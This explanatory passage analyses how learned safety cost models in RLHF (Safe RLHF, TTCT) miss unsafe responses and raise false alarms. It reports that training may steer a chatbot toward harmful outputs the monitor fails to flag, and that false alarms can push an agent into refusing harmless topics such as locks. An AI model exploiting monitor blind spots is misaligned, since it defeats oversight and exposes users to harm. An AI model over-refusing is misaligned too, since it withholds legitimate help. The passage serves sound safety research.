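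Pandit and colleagues collected expert verdicts that give a minimum estimate of how often their cost model misses unsafe responses. The model passed 786 of the 1,000 Safe RLHF responses, and experts judged 72 of those unsafe. Even if all 214 flagged responses were harmful, it missed 72 of 286, or 25%. It also passed 898 responses from the chatbot trained against it, of which 56 were unsafe, so it missed at least 56 of 158, or 35%. Training may have steered the chatbot towards responses the cost model misses, but comparing the two percentages cannot prove this because both are minimums.

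Evidence from the grid and robot worlds is more encouraging, because the program there can detect exactly when an agent breaks a rule. TTCT learned from the runs of an agent that moved at random, and trained agents behave quite differently. Even so, agents trained with TTCT broke the actual rules less often than agents trained on hand-written costs. These worlds may offer few ways to break a rule without TTCT detecting it, whereas a language model can phrase the same harmful advice in many ways.

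Human checks of the finished model's responses avoid the problem because they do not rely on the cost model. Safe RLHF's final harm rate of 2.45% comes from such checks. Dai and colleagues also collected new labels in each round and trained a new cost model on them, so they could correct misses that training had exploited in the previous round. The cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe with 96% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two. The added attack prompts may explain much of this drop. A designer can save labour by checking only responses that the cost model passes.

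False alarms can also push the agent to change harmless behaviour. If the cost model flags 5% of harmless responses, the measured rate cannot fall to 1% until the agent changes some of those responses too, for instance by refusing to talk about locks, and the multiplier keeps rising until the rate falls.

Even the human judgments are uncertain. Annotators for Safe RLHF agreed on safety only about two thirds of the time, so other annotators might have measured a different harm rate for the same responses.
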